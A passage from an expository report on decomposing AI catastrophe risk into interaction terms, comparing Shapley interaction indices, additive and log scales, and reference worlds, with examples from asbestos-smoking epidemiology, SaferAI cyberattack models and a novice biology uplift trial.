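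With four causes, each scenario with one or three causes present has weight 1/4, and each scenario with two has weight 1/8. Requiring an exact prediction for the full scenario is another form of the efficiency axiom. Tsai and colleagues proved that Faith-Shap is the only index fitted to the table in this way that satisfies the linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency axioms.

An example with three causes shows how the fit handles a combination too large to list. Suppose the risk is 1 when all three causes are present and 0 otherwise, and the report lists no combination larger than a pair. The causes are interchangeable, so every single-cause term has the same value x and every pair term has the same value y.

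The full scenario contains three single causes and three pairs, so 3x + 3y = 1, which means y = 1/3 − x. With one cause present, the prediction is x and the true value is 0. With two present, the prediction is 2x + y = x + 1/3, and the true value is again 0. There are three scenarios of each kind, all with the same weight. The best fit therefore minimises

x² + (x + 1/3)²

The minimum is at x = −1/6, which makes y = 1/2. The predictions are then −1/6 with one cause, 1/6 with two and 1 with three. The STI has x = 0 and y = 1/3, so it is right with one cause but predicts 1/3 with two. Its total squared error is 1/3, compared with 1/6 for Faith-Shap.

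This explains the negative single terms. The pair terms must be positive for the prediction to reach 1 in the full scenario, but positive pair terms overstate the risk when only two causes are present. Lowering the single terms reduces that error but introduces a smaller one when only one cause is present. The negative values correct the predictions and don't mean that any cause reduces risk.

In the running example, CAR contributes 3 points to each of its pairs and −1 to each of its members, while CMR contributes 1 to each pair and −0.33 to each member. Adding the dividends of the smaller combinations gives the SII's pair terms and the main effects, such as −1.33 for racing. These main effects are the same as those found earlier by subtracting half of the pair terms from the shares.

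A few scenarios show how well each report predicts the table:

| Causes present | v(S) | From the shares | From the STI, order 2 | From Faith-Shap, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 2.67 | 0 | −1.33 |
| C, R | 0 | 8.83 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| C, M, A | 8 | 13.33 | 10.67 | 9.33 |
| C, A, R | 9 | 12.33 | 9.67 | 9.33 |
| M, A, R | 1 | 9.83 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| C, M, A, R | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Largest error in any scenario | | 8.83 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

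Both order-2 reports are far better than the shares, and Faith-Shap is more accurate overall than the STI. But Faith-Shap predicts a negative risk for racing alone, while the STI gives the exact answer.

### k-SII, or n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, kept the SII for the largest combinations in the report and corrected the smaller terms so that all the terms add up to the whole risk. They called the results n-Shapley values, also known as k-SII in later papers.

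Their definition builds the report one order at a time. Order 1 consists of the Shapley shares. Each later order adds the SII terms of the new size, then adjusts every smaller term by a multiple of the new terms that contain it. The multipliers come from a fixed sequence, the Bernoulli numbers. The multiplier is −1/2 for a term one cause smaller than the new ones, 1/6 for a term two causes smaller, and 0 for a term three causes smaller.

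*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives a formula for k-SII. At order 2, a single term is again the share minus half the pair terms, so k-SII agrees with Faith-Shap on every term in the running example.

At order 3, the term for capability rises by a sixth of the sum of its two triple terms, from −1.33 to −1.33 + 8/6 = 0. The term for capability and racing falls by half of that sum, from 4 to 4 − 8/2 = 0. Every other term also equals its dividend. This is expected because Bordt and von Luxburg proved that k-SII, the STI and Faith-Shap coincide when no dividend involves more causes than the report's order. The fit is then also perfect, as *TT-FSI* (2026) notes for Faith-Shap.

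Faith-Shap and k-SII agree at order 2 in the running example only because its largest dividends are triples. *InstaSHAP* (2025) tabulates what happens to larger combinations. For a combination worth 1 point, a report of order 2 contains these amounts:

| Causes in the combination | STI: each pair | k-SII: each pair | k-SII: each single cause | Faith-Shap: each pair | Faith-Shap: each single cause |
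|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 3/10 | −1/5 |
| 10 | 1/45 | 1/9 | −2/5 | 3/55 | −8/55 |

The single terms of the STI are zero in every row. For the combination of ten, the 45 pair terms of k-SII sum to 5 points and its ten single terms to −4. For Faith-Shap, the sums are 2.45 and −1.45. As combinations grow, the sums for Faith-Shap approach 3 and −2, while those for k-SII grow in size without limit. So k-SII is efficient, but it keeps the inflation of the SII and offsets it with large negative single terms, so the total doesn't show it. With many causes and large combinations, Faith-Shap is the better choice of the two unless readers need the SII's pair values.

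### Where to put the larger combinations

Tsai and colleagues object that the STI "impoverishes lower-order interactions". At order 2, its term for a single cause depends only on what that cause does in the reference world, not on any scenario in which other causes are present. The pair terms must then make up the rest of the total, which distorts them too.

They illustrate this with eleven people who may work on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. A larger team produces 1 unit per person, minus a penalty for every pair of people because some pairs don't cooperate. Tsai and colleagues would expect an index to report about 1 for each person and about minus the penalty for each pair. At order 2, the results are:

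| Penalty per pair | STI: each person | STI: each pair | Faith-Shap: each person | Faith-Shap: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.191 |

With a penalty of 0.1, the STI has the wrong sign for pairs. With a penalty of 0.2, all eleven people together produce 0 units and every STI term is zero, even though a team of five would produce 3 units.

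A person working alone produces 0, although the pattern for larger teams would suggest 1. This exception creates a dividend of −3 for every group of three, +4 for every group of four and so on, up to −11 for the whole group. An index that starts from the empty scenario goes wrong because all of these dividends enter its pair terms.

In the other example from Tsai and colleagues, eleven relatives can each run a wind turbine. One person acting alone pays no building cost, because the family already owns a turbine. Larger groups pay to build, but the cost per turbine falls as more people join, so one would expect a positive interaction. The STI gives 3 for each person and −0.29 for each pair, while Faith-Shap gives 1.20 and 0.07. Again, the scenarios with one person don't fit the pattern of the others.

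These examples are good evidence that the STI can summarise a table badly, but weaker evidence that its single terms are wrong. In the first example, the correct answer to what one person can achieve alone is 0, and 0.95 would be misleading. Tsai and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that an attribution should also reflect what a person adds to larger groups, as the Shapley value does for single players.

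Dhamdhere and colleagues defend the opposite choice, in which terms smaller than k capture only interactions of exactly their own size. This makes the smaller terms easy to check. A reader who doubts that misuse should have a term of 1 needs to look at only one entry in the scenario table, v(M). By contrast, the −1.33 that Faith-Shap gives racing depends on the triples, and no scenario in the table corresponds to it. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) add in *SHAP-IQ* that nobody has found a simple formula that expresses Faith-Shap's smaller terms as averages of differences like those in the SII.

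The STI's best case is the AI system with three safeguards, where two failures are enough for a disaster. At order 2, the STI gives 0 for each failure and 1/3 for each pair, so readers learn that failures do harm only in combination. Faith-Shap and k-SII give 1/3 for each failure and 0 for each pair. These values fit better by squared error, but readers would conclude that a single failure causes a third of a disaster and that the safeguards don't back one another up, which is a worse mistake in a safety report than a poorer fit.

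The indices give each cause the same total share and differ only in how much of it they present as the cause's own effect and how much as joint. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, proved that dividing each Faith-Shap term equally among its members recovers the Shapley shares. For capability, that is −1.33 + (5 + 6 + 4)/2 = 6.17. The STI has the same property, since 0 + (4.67 + 5 + 2.67)/2 is also 6.17. PolySHAP also lets the analyst choose which combinations to include in the fit and still recovers the shares exactly. Forecasters could therefore fit the pairs CM and CA and the triple CAR without listing all the other pairs.

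In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) call the STI "top-distributing" because it moves the risk from combinations too large to list into the largest combinations listed. They think this can be an advantage or a disadvantage, depending on the goal. They also describe a compromise, Recursive Shapley, which applies the Shapley value twice. In a version that leaves single and pair dividends unchanged, the 6 points of CAR would be split into 0.67 for each of its three causes and 1.33 for each of its three pairs. None of these shares is negative, but the single causes again receive risk that none of them can produce alone.

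No theorem has settled which extension of the Shapley value to interactions is right. *SHAP-IQ* treats the question as open, and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) still provides formulas for both Faith-Shap and the STI.

For a report on joint risk, the STI seems the safer default of the two. Its single terms describe scenarios that forecasters estimated, and it never turns a triple into a negative effect of a single cause. Faith-Shap is preferable when readers will use the terms to approximate scenarios that the report omits. With only a few causes, a report can often avoid the choice by raising the order until the indices agree. It can also list the dividends of single causes and pairs and put everything else on one line. In the running example, the list would be M 1, CM 4, CA 3 and larger combinations 8. This list is less detailed than a set of pair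 terms, but it adds up to the whole risk and requires no rule for splitting triples.

### Four reports of the same risk

The table below shows four ways to report the running example. A dash means the report has no such term. The sums are exact before rounding.

| Term | Shares and SII pairs | STI, order 2 | Faith-Shap or k-SII, order 2 | STI, Faith-Shap or k-SII, order 3 (the dividends) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
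| C | 6.17 | 0 | −1.33 | 0 |
| M | 3.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| A | 3.50 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| R | 2.67 | 0 | −1.33 | 0 |
| CM | 5 | 4.67 | 5 | 4 |
| CA | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| CR | 4 | 2.67 | 4 | 0 |
| AR | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| MR | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| MA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CAR | – | – | – | 6 |
| CMR | – | – | – | 2 |
| Sum | 16 for the shares alone | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Suited to show | how strongly each pair interacts on average across backgrounds | what each cause does alone in the reference world, with all other risk divided among pairs | the closest approximation to the scenario table using only single causes and pairs | which exact combinations produce the risk |

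## How the scale and the reference world set the size and sign of an interaction

All the interaction terms so far measure changes in risk as differences, in percentage points. Measuring the same changes as ratios can make the interaction much smaller or reverse its sign.

### Asbestos, smoking and lung cancer

Lung cancer is the classic example. In 1979, Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman compared asbestos insulation workers with more than 73,000 men from a large American Cancer Society study. The American Medical Association's Council on Scientific Affairs reprinted their results in *Asbestos-Related Diseases* (1984). The rates are lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years, standardised for age:

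| | Death rate | Excess over neither | Ratio to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Asbestos only | 58 | 47 | 5.2 |
| Smoking only | 123 | 111 | 10.9 |
| Both | 602 | 590 | 53.2 |

(The columns don't match exactly because of rounding.)

On the additive scale, the two exposures have a positive interaction of 590 − 47 − 111 = 432 deaths per 100,000 man-years, which is 73 percent of the excess death rate among men with both.

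The log scale uses the same second difference, but with logarithms of the total risk r:

ln r(both) − ln r(i) − ln r(j) + ln r(neither)

On the logarithmic scale, the interaction is zero when the ratios multiply. Asbestos alone multiplies the death rate by 5.2 and smoking alone by 10.9, so with no interaction the two together would multiply it by about 57. The actual ratio is 53.2, which is 0.94 times that. The interaction is the logarithm of 0.94, or −0.06, so asbestos and smoking are slightly redundant on this scale.

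The negative sign of the log-scale interaction depends on very few cases. In a table of earlier studies, Muscat and colleagues (1995) list 276 lung cancer cases among the insulation workers, apparently only four of them in men who had never smoked. With three such cases, the rate for asbestos alone would be roughly 44, and the combined ratio would be about 1.25 times the product of the separate ratios, which would make the log-scale interaction positive. The additive interaction would barely change, from 432 to about 447.

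Results differ for other groups of workers. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (2015) combined 17 studies and found that the joint effect was more than additive but less than multiplicative. In its cohort studies, the ratios were 2.72 for asbestos, 6.42 for smoking and 8.90 for both, about half the product of the first two.

Liddell and Armstrong (2002), in *The combination of effects on lung cancer of cigarette smoking and exposure*, found almost no additive interaction between smoking and asbestos among asbestos miners and millers in Quebec. They measured each group's lung cancer mortality as a ratio to that of a standard population. Asbestos raised this ratio by 0.33 in non-smokers (from 0.29 to 0.62) and by 0.35 in the other men (from 1.37 to 1.72). But it more than doubled the non-smokers' mortality and raised that of the others by only a quarter, which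 is a clear negative interaction on the log scale. Liddell and Armstrong saw no good reason to expect interactions to follow any simple rule.

If both causes have an effect, an interaction must appear on at least one of the two scales, as VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, point out. Suppose the ratios multiply exactly. The additive interaction is then

[r(i) − r(neither)] × [r(j) − r(neither)] / r(neither)

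which is zero only if one of the causes does nothing. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* nevertheless lists the Quebec workers as having neither kind of interaction. That can only mean that the analysis had too little data to detect one. So "these causes interact" is an incomplete statement until it includes the scale.

### The relative excess risk due to interaction

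Epidemiologists often know ratios but not absolute risks, especially when they start from a group of patients and look back at their exposures. They can still measure additive interaction with the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

RERI = RR(both) − RR(i) − RR(j) + 1

Each RR is a risk divided by the risk with neither exposure. The RERI is the ordinary second difference divided by that reference risk, so it always has the same sign as the additive interaction. For the insulation workers, the RERI is 53.2 − 5.2 − 10.9 + 1 = 38.1. The combined ratio of 53.2 is the sum of 1 for the background risk, 4.2 for asbestos, 9.9 for smoking and 38.1 for the interaction.

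The RERI could be useful for AI risk. Two forecasters may agree that racing triples a certain risk, even if their estimates of its size differ by a factor of a hundred. If they agree on all three risk ratios in the RERI, they also agree on whether the additive interaction is positive.

VanderWeele and Knol warn that a larger relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) in one population doesn't imply a larger additive interaction there, because the reference risks may differ. A RERI of 38.1 means more than 400 extra deaths per 100,000 man-years if the reference rate is 11 per 100,000, but only about 42 if it is 1.1.

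### Which scale to use for decisions

VanderWeele and Knol's main argument for the additive scale is that it shows where limited resources would help the most people. Suppose there are 100 doses of a drug and two groups of patients. The drug raises the chance of a cure from 2 to 5 percent in the first group and from 4 to 9 percent in the second. The ratio is higher in the first group, 2.5 against 2.25, but 100 doses would cure three more people in the first group and five more in the second. Anyone who wants to cure as many people as possible should therefore compare the differences instead of the ratios.

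They apply the same reasoning to asbestos in homes, using another set of lung cancer data. Asbestos multiplied the risk by about 6 in non-smokers and by less than 5 in smokers. But it added 3.6 percentage points to the smokers' risk and only 0.6 points to the non-smokers', so removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

This preference for the additive scale is widespread. The 2007 STROBE statement, a guideline for reporting observational studies, describes a consensus for using the additive scale in public health and clinical decisions (quoted in Thompson and Zhao, 2020, *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*). *Health Effects of Exposure to Radon* (National Research Council, 1999) also counts anything more than additive as synergy for public health purposes, though it says the right scale depends on the purpose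 of the analysis.

Researchers mostly report ratios. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review in which only one of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals reported a measure of additive interaction. They suspect the reason is convenience, since standard software prints the multiplicative term automatically.

There are better reasons to use ratios. Some research on meta-analyses suggests that ratios vary less between studies than differences do, although VanderWeele and Knol think this may only reflect the statistical power of the tests. If ratios are more stable, forecasters could more safely apply a ratio from one setting to another. Ratios also suit causes that act on successive steps of one process. If twice as many people attempt an attack and each attempt is three times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes is six times as high, and the two ratios fully explain the increase.

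VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales in most cases. A report on AI risk should put the additive scale first, because its readers mostly want to know how much risk a measure would remove. The log scale can then be used to check whether the interaction is larger than multiplying the separate effects would produce.

### The SaferAI cyberattack models

One published analysis of AI risk already uses Shapley values on the log scale. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The attacks range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

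Each model calculates the expected yearly losses in dollars by multiplying four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

Murray and colleagues first estimated these factors for a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help, then for attackers with the best AI systems of October 2025 and for attackers whose AI could do every task in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

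Human experts supplied the AI-related estimates for only one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the factors, discussed their disagreements, and then made a second round of estimates. For the other eight models, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five fictional experts, and a human specialist then checked its estimates for implausible values.

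Claude also estimated the factors for the ransomware model, so Murray and colleagues could compare its estimates with the specialists'. Its probabilities were on average within 6 percent of theirs, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The specialists expected a much larger increase in total losses than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Those differences matter for the attribution because three of the four factors are quantities.

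Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the change in log risk among the four factors, then rescaled the shares so that their absolute values summed to 100 percent. No factor was the clear driver, and the same factor was often crucial in one model and unimportant or negative in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. In the espionage model, all four factors fell when attackers used the AI of October 2025.

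Some of the negative shares may not reflect a real effect of AI. Claude mentions in its explanations that unreliable AI tools can hinder attackers, which is plausible. But Claude also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline did. When a baseline has a long tail of very high values, a narrower range lowers the average even if AI makes no difference.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative, say nobody should interpret them as forecasts, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They do think the results can help with relative comparisons, such as setting priorities. The finding that no factor dominates is one such comparison, but it too depends mostly on one language model's estimates.

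### Why the interactions are zero by construction

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Let a and p be the baseline number of attackers and probability of success, a′ and p′ the same factors with AI, and K the product of the other two factors. The second difference in log risk is

ln(K a′p′) − ln(K a′p) − ln(K ap′) + ln(K ap) = 0

K, a, a′, p and p′ each appear as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign, so they cancel whatever their values. The same happens for every pair in every background, and therefore for every triple and for all four factors together. Every index from the earlier sections would be zero for every combination.

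Each factor's Shapley share is the logarithm of its own increase, such as ln(a′/a) for the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues chose logs partly because Shapley shares add up, and logs turn the product of their factors into a sum. They also wanted to avoid a known problem in which the Shapley value gives necessary factors too little credit because it splits the credit with other factors.

Suppose AI makes each successful attack ten times as damaging and doubles the number of attackers, so losses rise from 1 to 20. Without logs, damage per attack adds 9 to losses if it changes first and 18 if it changes second. Its share is the average, 13.5 of the 19 added, or 71 percent. The number of attackers accounts for the other 5.5, or 29 percent. On the log scale, the shares are 77 and 23 percent. The additive shares are closer together because the two factors split the joint part equally.

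Logs are sensible for comparing single factors across nine models with very different losses. But multiplying the factors and then taking logs makes the interactions zero for any set of estimates, so the zeros are not a finding about cyberattacks.

To find a log-scale interaction, someone would have to estimate the intermediate scenarios separately. In one such scenario, AI attracts new attackers but doesn't make their attacks any better. The probability of success could then fall, because the newcomers might be less skilled than existing attackers. The SaferAI attribution rules out this effect by using the same baseline probability of success whether or not the number of attackers has changed.

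Murray and colleagues themselves mention another possible connection. If attacks succeed more often, more people may want to try them. The increase in attackers would then depend on the increase in success, but their formula treats the two as separate factors.

### Four factors that each rise by half

The additive scale gives a very different picture of the same kind of model. Suppose AI raises each of the four factors by half. Losses are then 1.5⁴ = 5.06 times the baseline, an increase of 4.06. Expanding (1 + 0.5)⁴ gives the dividends:

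- The four single factors contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2.00.
- The six pairs contribute 6 × 0.25 = 1.50.
- The four triples contribute 4 × 0.125 = 0.50.
- All four factors together contribute 0.06.

About half of the added loss is therefore joint. On the log scale, each factor's share is ln 1.5 = 0.405, and the shares add up to the whole increase, ln 5.06 = 1.62, so none of it is joint.

The joint part of the additive increase grows quickly with the size of the changes:

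| Rise in each factor | Losses multiplied by | From single factors | From combinations | Joint part of the increase | Log share of each factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.46 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 14% | 0.095 |
| 50% | 5.06 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 51% | 0.405 |
| 100% | 16 | 4 | 11 | 73% | 0.693 |

For small changes, the two scales give nearly the same result. Catastrophic risk estimates usually involve large changes, and in those cases a forecaster can truthfully describe the risk in the same model as mostly joint or not joint at all, depending on the scale.

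Suppose defenders can return the probability of success to its baseline. If the other three factors have each risen by half, losses fall from 5.06 to 3.38 times the baseline loss, a reduction of 1.69. If the other factors haven't changed, losses fall from 1.5 to 1, a reduction of 0.5. The defence saves more than three times as much money in the first case, but its effect on the log scale is 0.405 in both. The money it saves therefore depends on the other factors, even though the interactions on the log scale are zero.

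### The ceiling on probabilities

Dollar losses can keep growing, but a probability can't exceed 100 percent, and this limit can produce negative interactions between causes that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose there are two independent routes to the same catastrophe, each with a probability of 50 percent. The chance of at least one is

0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Neither route makes the other less likely, but the interaction is 75 − 50 − 50 + 0 = −25 percentage points, which looks like strong redundancy. It is negative because in a quarter of cases both routes would have led to the catastrophe, which can only happen once.

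The interaction is zero on the scale −ln(1 − risk). Avoiding a catastrophe requires avoiding both routes, and the routes are independent, so the probabilities of avoiding each one multiply. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Each route alone has a value of −ln 0.5 = 0.693, and the two together have a value of −ln 0.25 = 1.386, exactly twice as much.

For two independent routes, the ceiling always subtracts the product of the two probabilities from their sum. At 5 percent each, that is only 0.25 percentage points, so forecasters who think the total risk is small can ignore it. Forecasters who put several causes at 30 or 40 percent should expect large negative interaction terms on the additive scale, even if the causes are independent.

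In the running example, misuse and misalignment have an additive interaction of zero in every background. If the reference world has a risk of 1 percent, the total risks with capability and racing present are 1 percent with neither, 8 percent with misuse, 10 percent with misalignment and 17 percent with both. The three scales then disagree about this pair:

| Scale | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
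| Additive | 17 − 8 − 10 + 1 | 0 |
| Log | ln [(17 × 1) / (8 × 10)] | −1.55 |
| −ln(1 − risk) | ln [(0.92 × 0.90) / (0.83 × 0.99)] | +0.008 |

The log scale gives strong redundancy because misuse multiplies the risk by 8 without misalignment but only by 1.7 with it. The last scale gives very slight synergy because the total risk is 17 percent, while two independent routes would produce 16.4 percent.

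All of these calculations are correct. The first row shows how many points of risk misuse adds, and the last shows whether misuse and misalignment are separate routes to disaster. The log scale is for testing whether the two multiply each other's effects, which few readers of this example would ask because nothing in it suggests that they should.

### What "absent" means for each cause

Forecasters also have to define the reference world. "No misalignment" has a fairly clear meaning, at least in principle, but "no racing" might mean a single developer, several developers who have agreed on safety tests, or the level of competition in some past year. "No capability" might mean a world without AI or one with the systems of a few years ago.

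The choice of reference world can change even the total. For example, a National Research Council report estimates that about 10 percent of lung cancers in the United States would disappear if no house contained any radon, a radioactive gas that causes the disease. Bringing only the houses with high levels down to a recommended limit would prevent about 3 percent. Both figures are correct, but only the second reduction is achievable.

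In Murray and colleagues' baseline, attackers have no AI, or only AI that can't solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study. This baseline suits measuring how much AI helps attackers, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release one more model, since attackers already have others.

Their log scale also doesn't work when the baseline is zero, because no ratio can describe an increase from zero. Murray and colleagues mention attacks that don't happen yet, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium processing plant, for which the baseline number of attackers is zero. This is a serious drawback for catastrophic risks, many of which have never happened. The additive scale still works in such cases, although the estimates may be poor.

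Moving the reference level also redistributes risk among the terms. Suppose the forecasters in the running example decide that ending competition completely is unrealistic. Their new reference world has half as much racing, and racing at that level has half its full effect. Or suppose they take capable systems as given and include capability in the reference world. The full scenario stays the same in each case, and so does the risk in every scenario that the tables still share:

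| Term | Original reference world | Half as much racing in the reference world | Capability in the reference world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capability | 6.17 | 6.83 | – |
| Share of misuse | 3.67 | 3.83 | 6 |
| Share of misalignment | 3.50 | 4 | 6 |
| Share of racing | 2.67 | 1.33 | 4 |
| SII of misalignment and racing | 3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| SII of capability and misalignment | 6 | 7.5 | – |
| SII of misuse and racing | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
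| Total risk above the reference world | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Part that belongs to single causes | 1 | 1 | 8 |

If the reference world has half as much racing, racing's share halves and the race–misalignment term falls from 3 to 1.5. The rest of that risk moves to other terms. For instance, some of the danger from capable misaligned systems that used to require a race now appears without one.

Including capability in the reference world instead raises racing's share from 2.67 to 4 points and doubles the race–misalignment term from 3 to 6. Single causes now account for half of the total, up from one sixteenth. Misuse alone, for example, adds 5 points because the capable systems it needs are already there. So the claim that AI risk is "mostly joint" may only reflect the choice of a reference world without capable AI.

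The total stays at 16 here because neither capability nor racing adds any risk on its own. In general, raising the reference level of a harmful cause would also reduce the total.

On the log scale, the terms also depend on the reference risk. Lowering the reference risk in the running example from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, with every entry in the scenario table unchanged, would leave the additive terms the same but change the log-scale interaction of misuse and misalignment, with the other two causes present, from −1.55 to −3.69. Forecasters often know least about the very small risk of a safe world, which is another reason to prefer the additive scale.

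The size of an interaction also depends on the level at which a cause counts as present. A later study of 2,377 North American insulators, summarised in The ASCO Post, found that asbestos and smoking together raised the lung cancer death rate more than 28-fold. Among smokers whose asbestos exposure had also scarred their lungs, the increase was 36.8-fold. A single "asbestos and smoking" term for both groups would have to average over them.

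VanderWeele and Knol note that the interaction can even change sign between one pair of levels and another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that capability has three levels and the risk above the reference world is:

| | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No racing | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Racing | 0 | 8 | 20 |

From low to medium capability, the interaction with racing is 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 6 points. From medium to high, it is 20 − 8 − 18 + 2 = −4 points. One possible explanation is that careful testing catches most problems in medium systems, so skipping it adds a lot of risk, while highly capable systems are dangerous with or without testing. A report that compares only low with high capability would give the sum, 2 points. Its readers would see a mild synergy and miss that racing matters most at medium capability and that its effect shrinks from medium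 to high.

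## What a misuse–capability term and a race–misalignment term would measure

A pair term depends on four risk estimates, so forecasters need to describe the world each estimate applies to. Some of those worlds have never existed, and experiments can reproduce only parts of the others.

### Misuse and capability

With misalignment and racing at their reference levels, the four scenarios for misuse and capability are:

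| Scenario | What forecasters must imagine | Risk in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Reference-level AI, and nobody trying to use it for mass harm | 0 |
| Misuse only | People who want to cause mass harm, but have only reference-level AI | 1 |
| Capability only | Powerful AI, and nobody trying to use it for mass harm | 0 |
| Both | People who want to cause mass harm and have powerful AI | 5 |

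The second difference is 5 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 4 points. It is positive if capable AI gives malicious people something they lacked. Grey and Segerie expect AI to remove bottlenecks, so that one motivated person could do what used to take a team of experts with significant resources.

The misuse–capability term would be close to zero if malicious people already had the skills they needed, or if they lacked something AI can't supply, such as laboratory equipment. It would be negative if capable AI helped defenders more than attackers, for example by spotting suspicious DNA orders.

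The capability-only scenario has never existed, because there have always been malicious people. Forecasters could instead put today's malicious people in the reference world. In the running example, capability alone would then add 4 points, because the people who would misuse it are already in that world. The misuse–capability term would measure only the effect of additional malicious people.

### The novice trial

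In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a randomised trial to test whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners with potentially dangerous laboratory skills. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The rest could use only the internet.

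The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the intermediate steps. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

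Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers also warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

Even a much larger trial of this design would not estimate an interaction by itself. The second difference for misuse and capability is a difference between two contrasts:

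[v(CM) − v(M)] − [v(C) − v(∅)]

Everyone in the trial was trying to complete the tasks, and so stood in for a person with a harmful goal. Only access to AI varied. The trial therefore provides evidence about the first bracket (what AI adds when someone is trying) but not the second (what AI adds when nobody is).

Forecasters can fill the gap by assuming that capable AI adds no risk without malicious users, as in the running example. The second bracket is then zero, and the first is the whole interaction. But legitimate researchers with better tools might also have more accidents, which would make the second bracket positive and the interaction smaller. Forecasters also can't take either bracket directly from the trial, because it measured success at laboratory tasks and not the risk of a catastrophe.

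Hong and colleagues did test for some interactions between AI access and participants' backgrounds. They found no sign that AI's effect on participants' success at growing cells depended on nonverbal reasoning, biology experience or previous use of LLMs. This is weak evidence that no such interactions exist, because the trial had few experienced people to compare with the beginners. Eighty-four percent of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience.

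A trial designed to measure an interaction would vary a second factor, such as training. It could recruit both novices and trained biologists and give AI to half of each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raised success from 5 to 7 percent among novices and from 40 to 55 percent among biologists. The additive interaction of AI and training would be 15 − 2 = 13 percentage points, even though AI multiplied success by about 1.4 in both groups.

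AI seems to help novices much more with tasks they can do on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent (odds ratio 4.16). In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because videos show manual technique better. A forecaster who thinks knowledge is the main obstacle to building a biological weapon should therefore give a larger misuse–capability term than one who thinks the main obstacle is manual skill.

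### Skilled and unskilled attackers

A single misuse term covers everyone from amateurs to governments, and AI may not help them equally. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more from AI than novices do because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, but experts also have less to learn.

Studies of ordinary work have mixed results. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reviews some in which AI benefits experienced people more and others in which it slows professionals down or lowers the quality of work on long tasks. AI could also narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled people when time is short and widen it when time is unlimited.

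SaferAI's cyberattack models don't show a clear pattern either. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of their nine models, with the largest relative increase for phishing by amateurs. They estimated that it reduced expected losses in the other two, which cover espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. But comparing phishing with espionage doesn't isolate the effect of the attackers' skill, because the two also differ in methods, targets and damage.

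The models do compare the same class of attacker with different targets. For ransomware, AI attracted more attackers to small companies but hardly any more to large ones. For attacks on infrastructure, AI increased the number of attackers more for large targets, but increased the number of successful attacks more for small ones.

A misuse–capability term may also be small at one level of capability and large at the next. Most of the estimates came from Claude, and its explanations often involved narrow bottlenecks. For attacks on large infrastructure, its explanation was that the AI of October 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that AI able to do every task in the benchmarks probably could.

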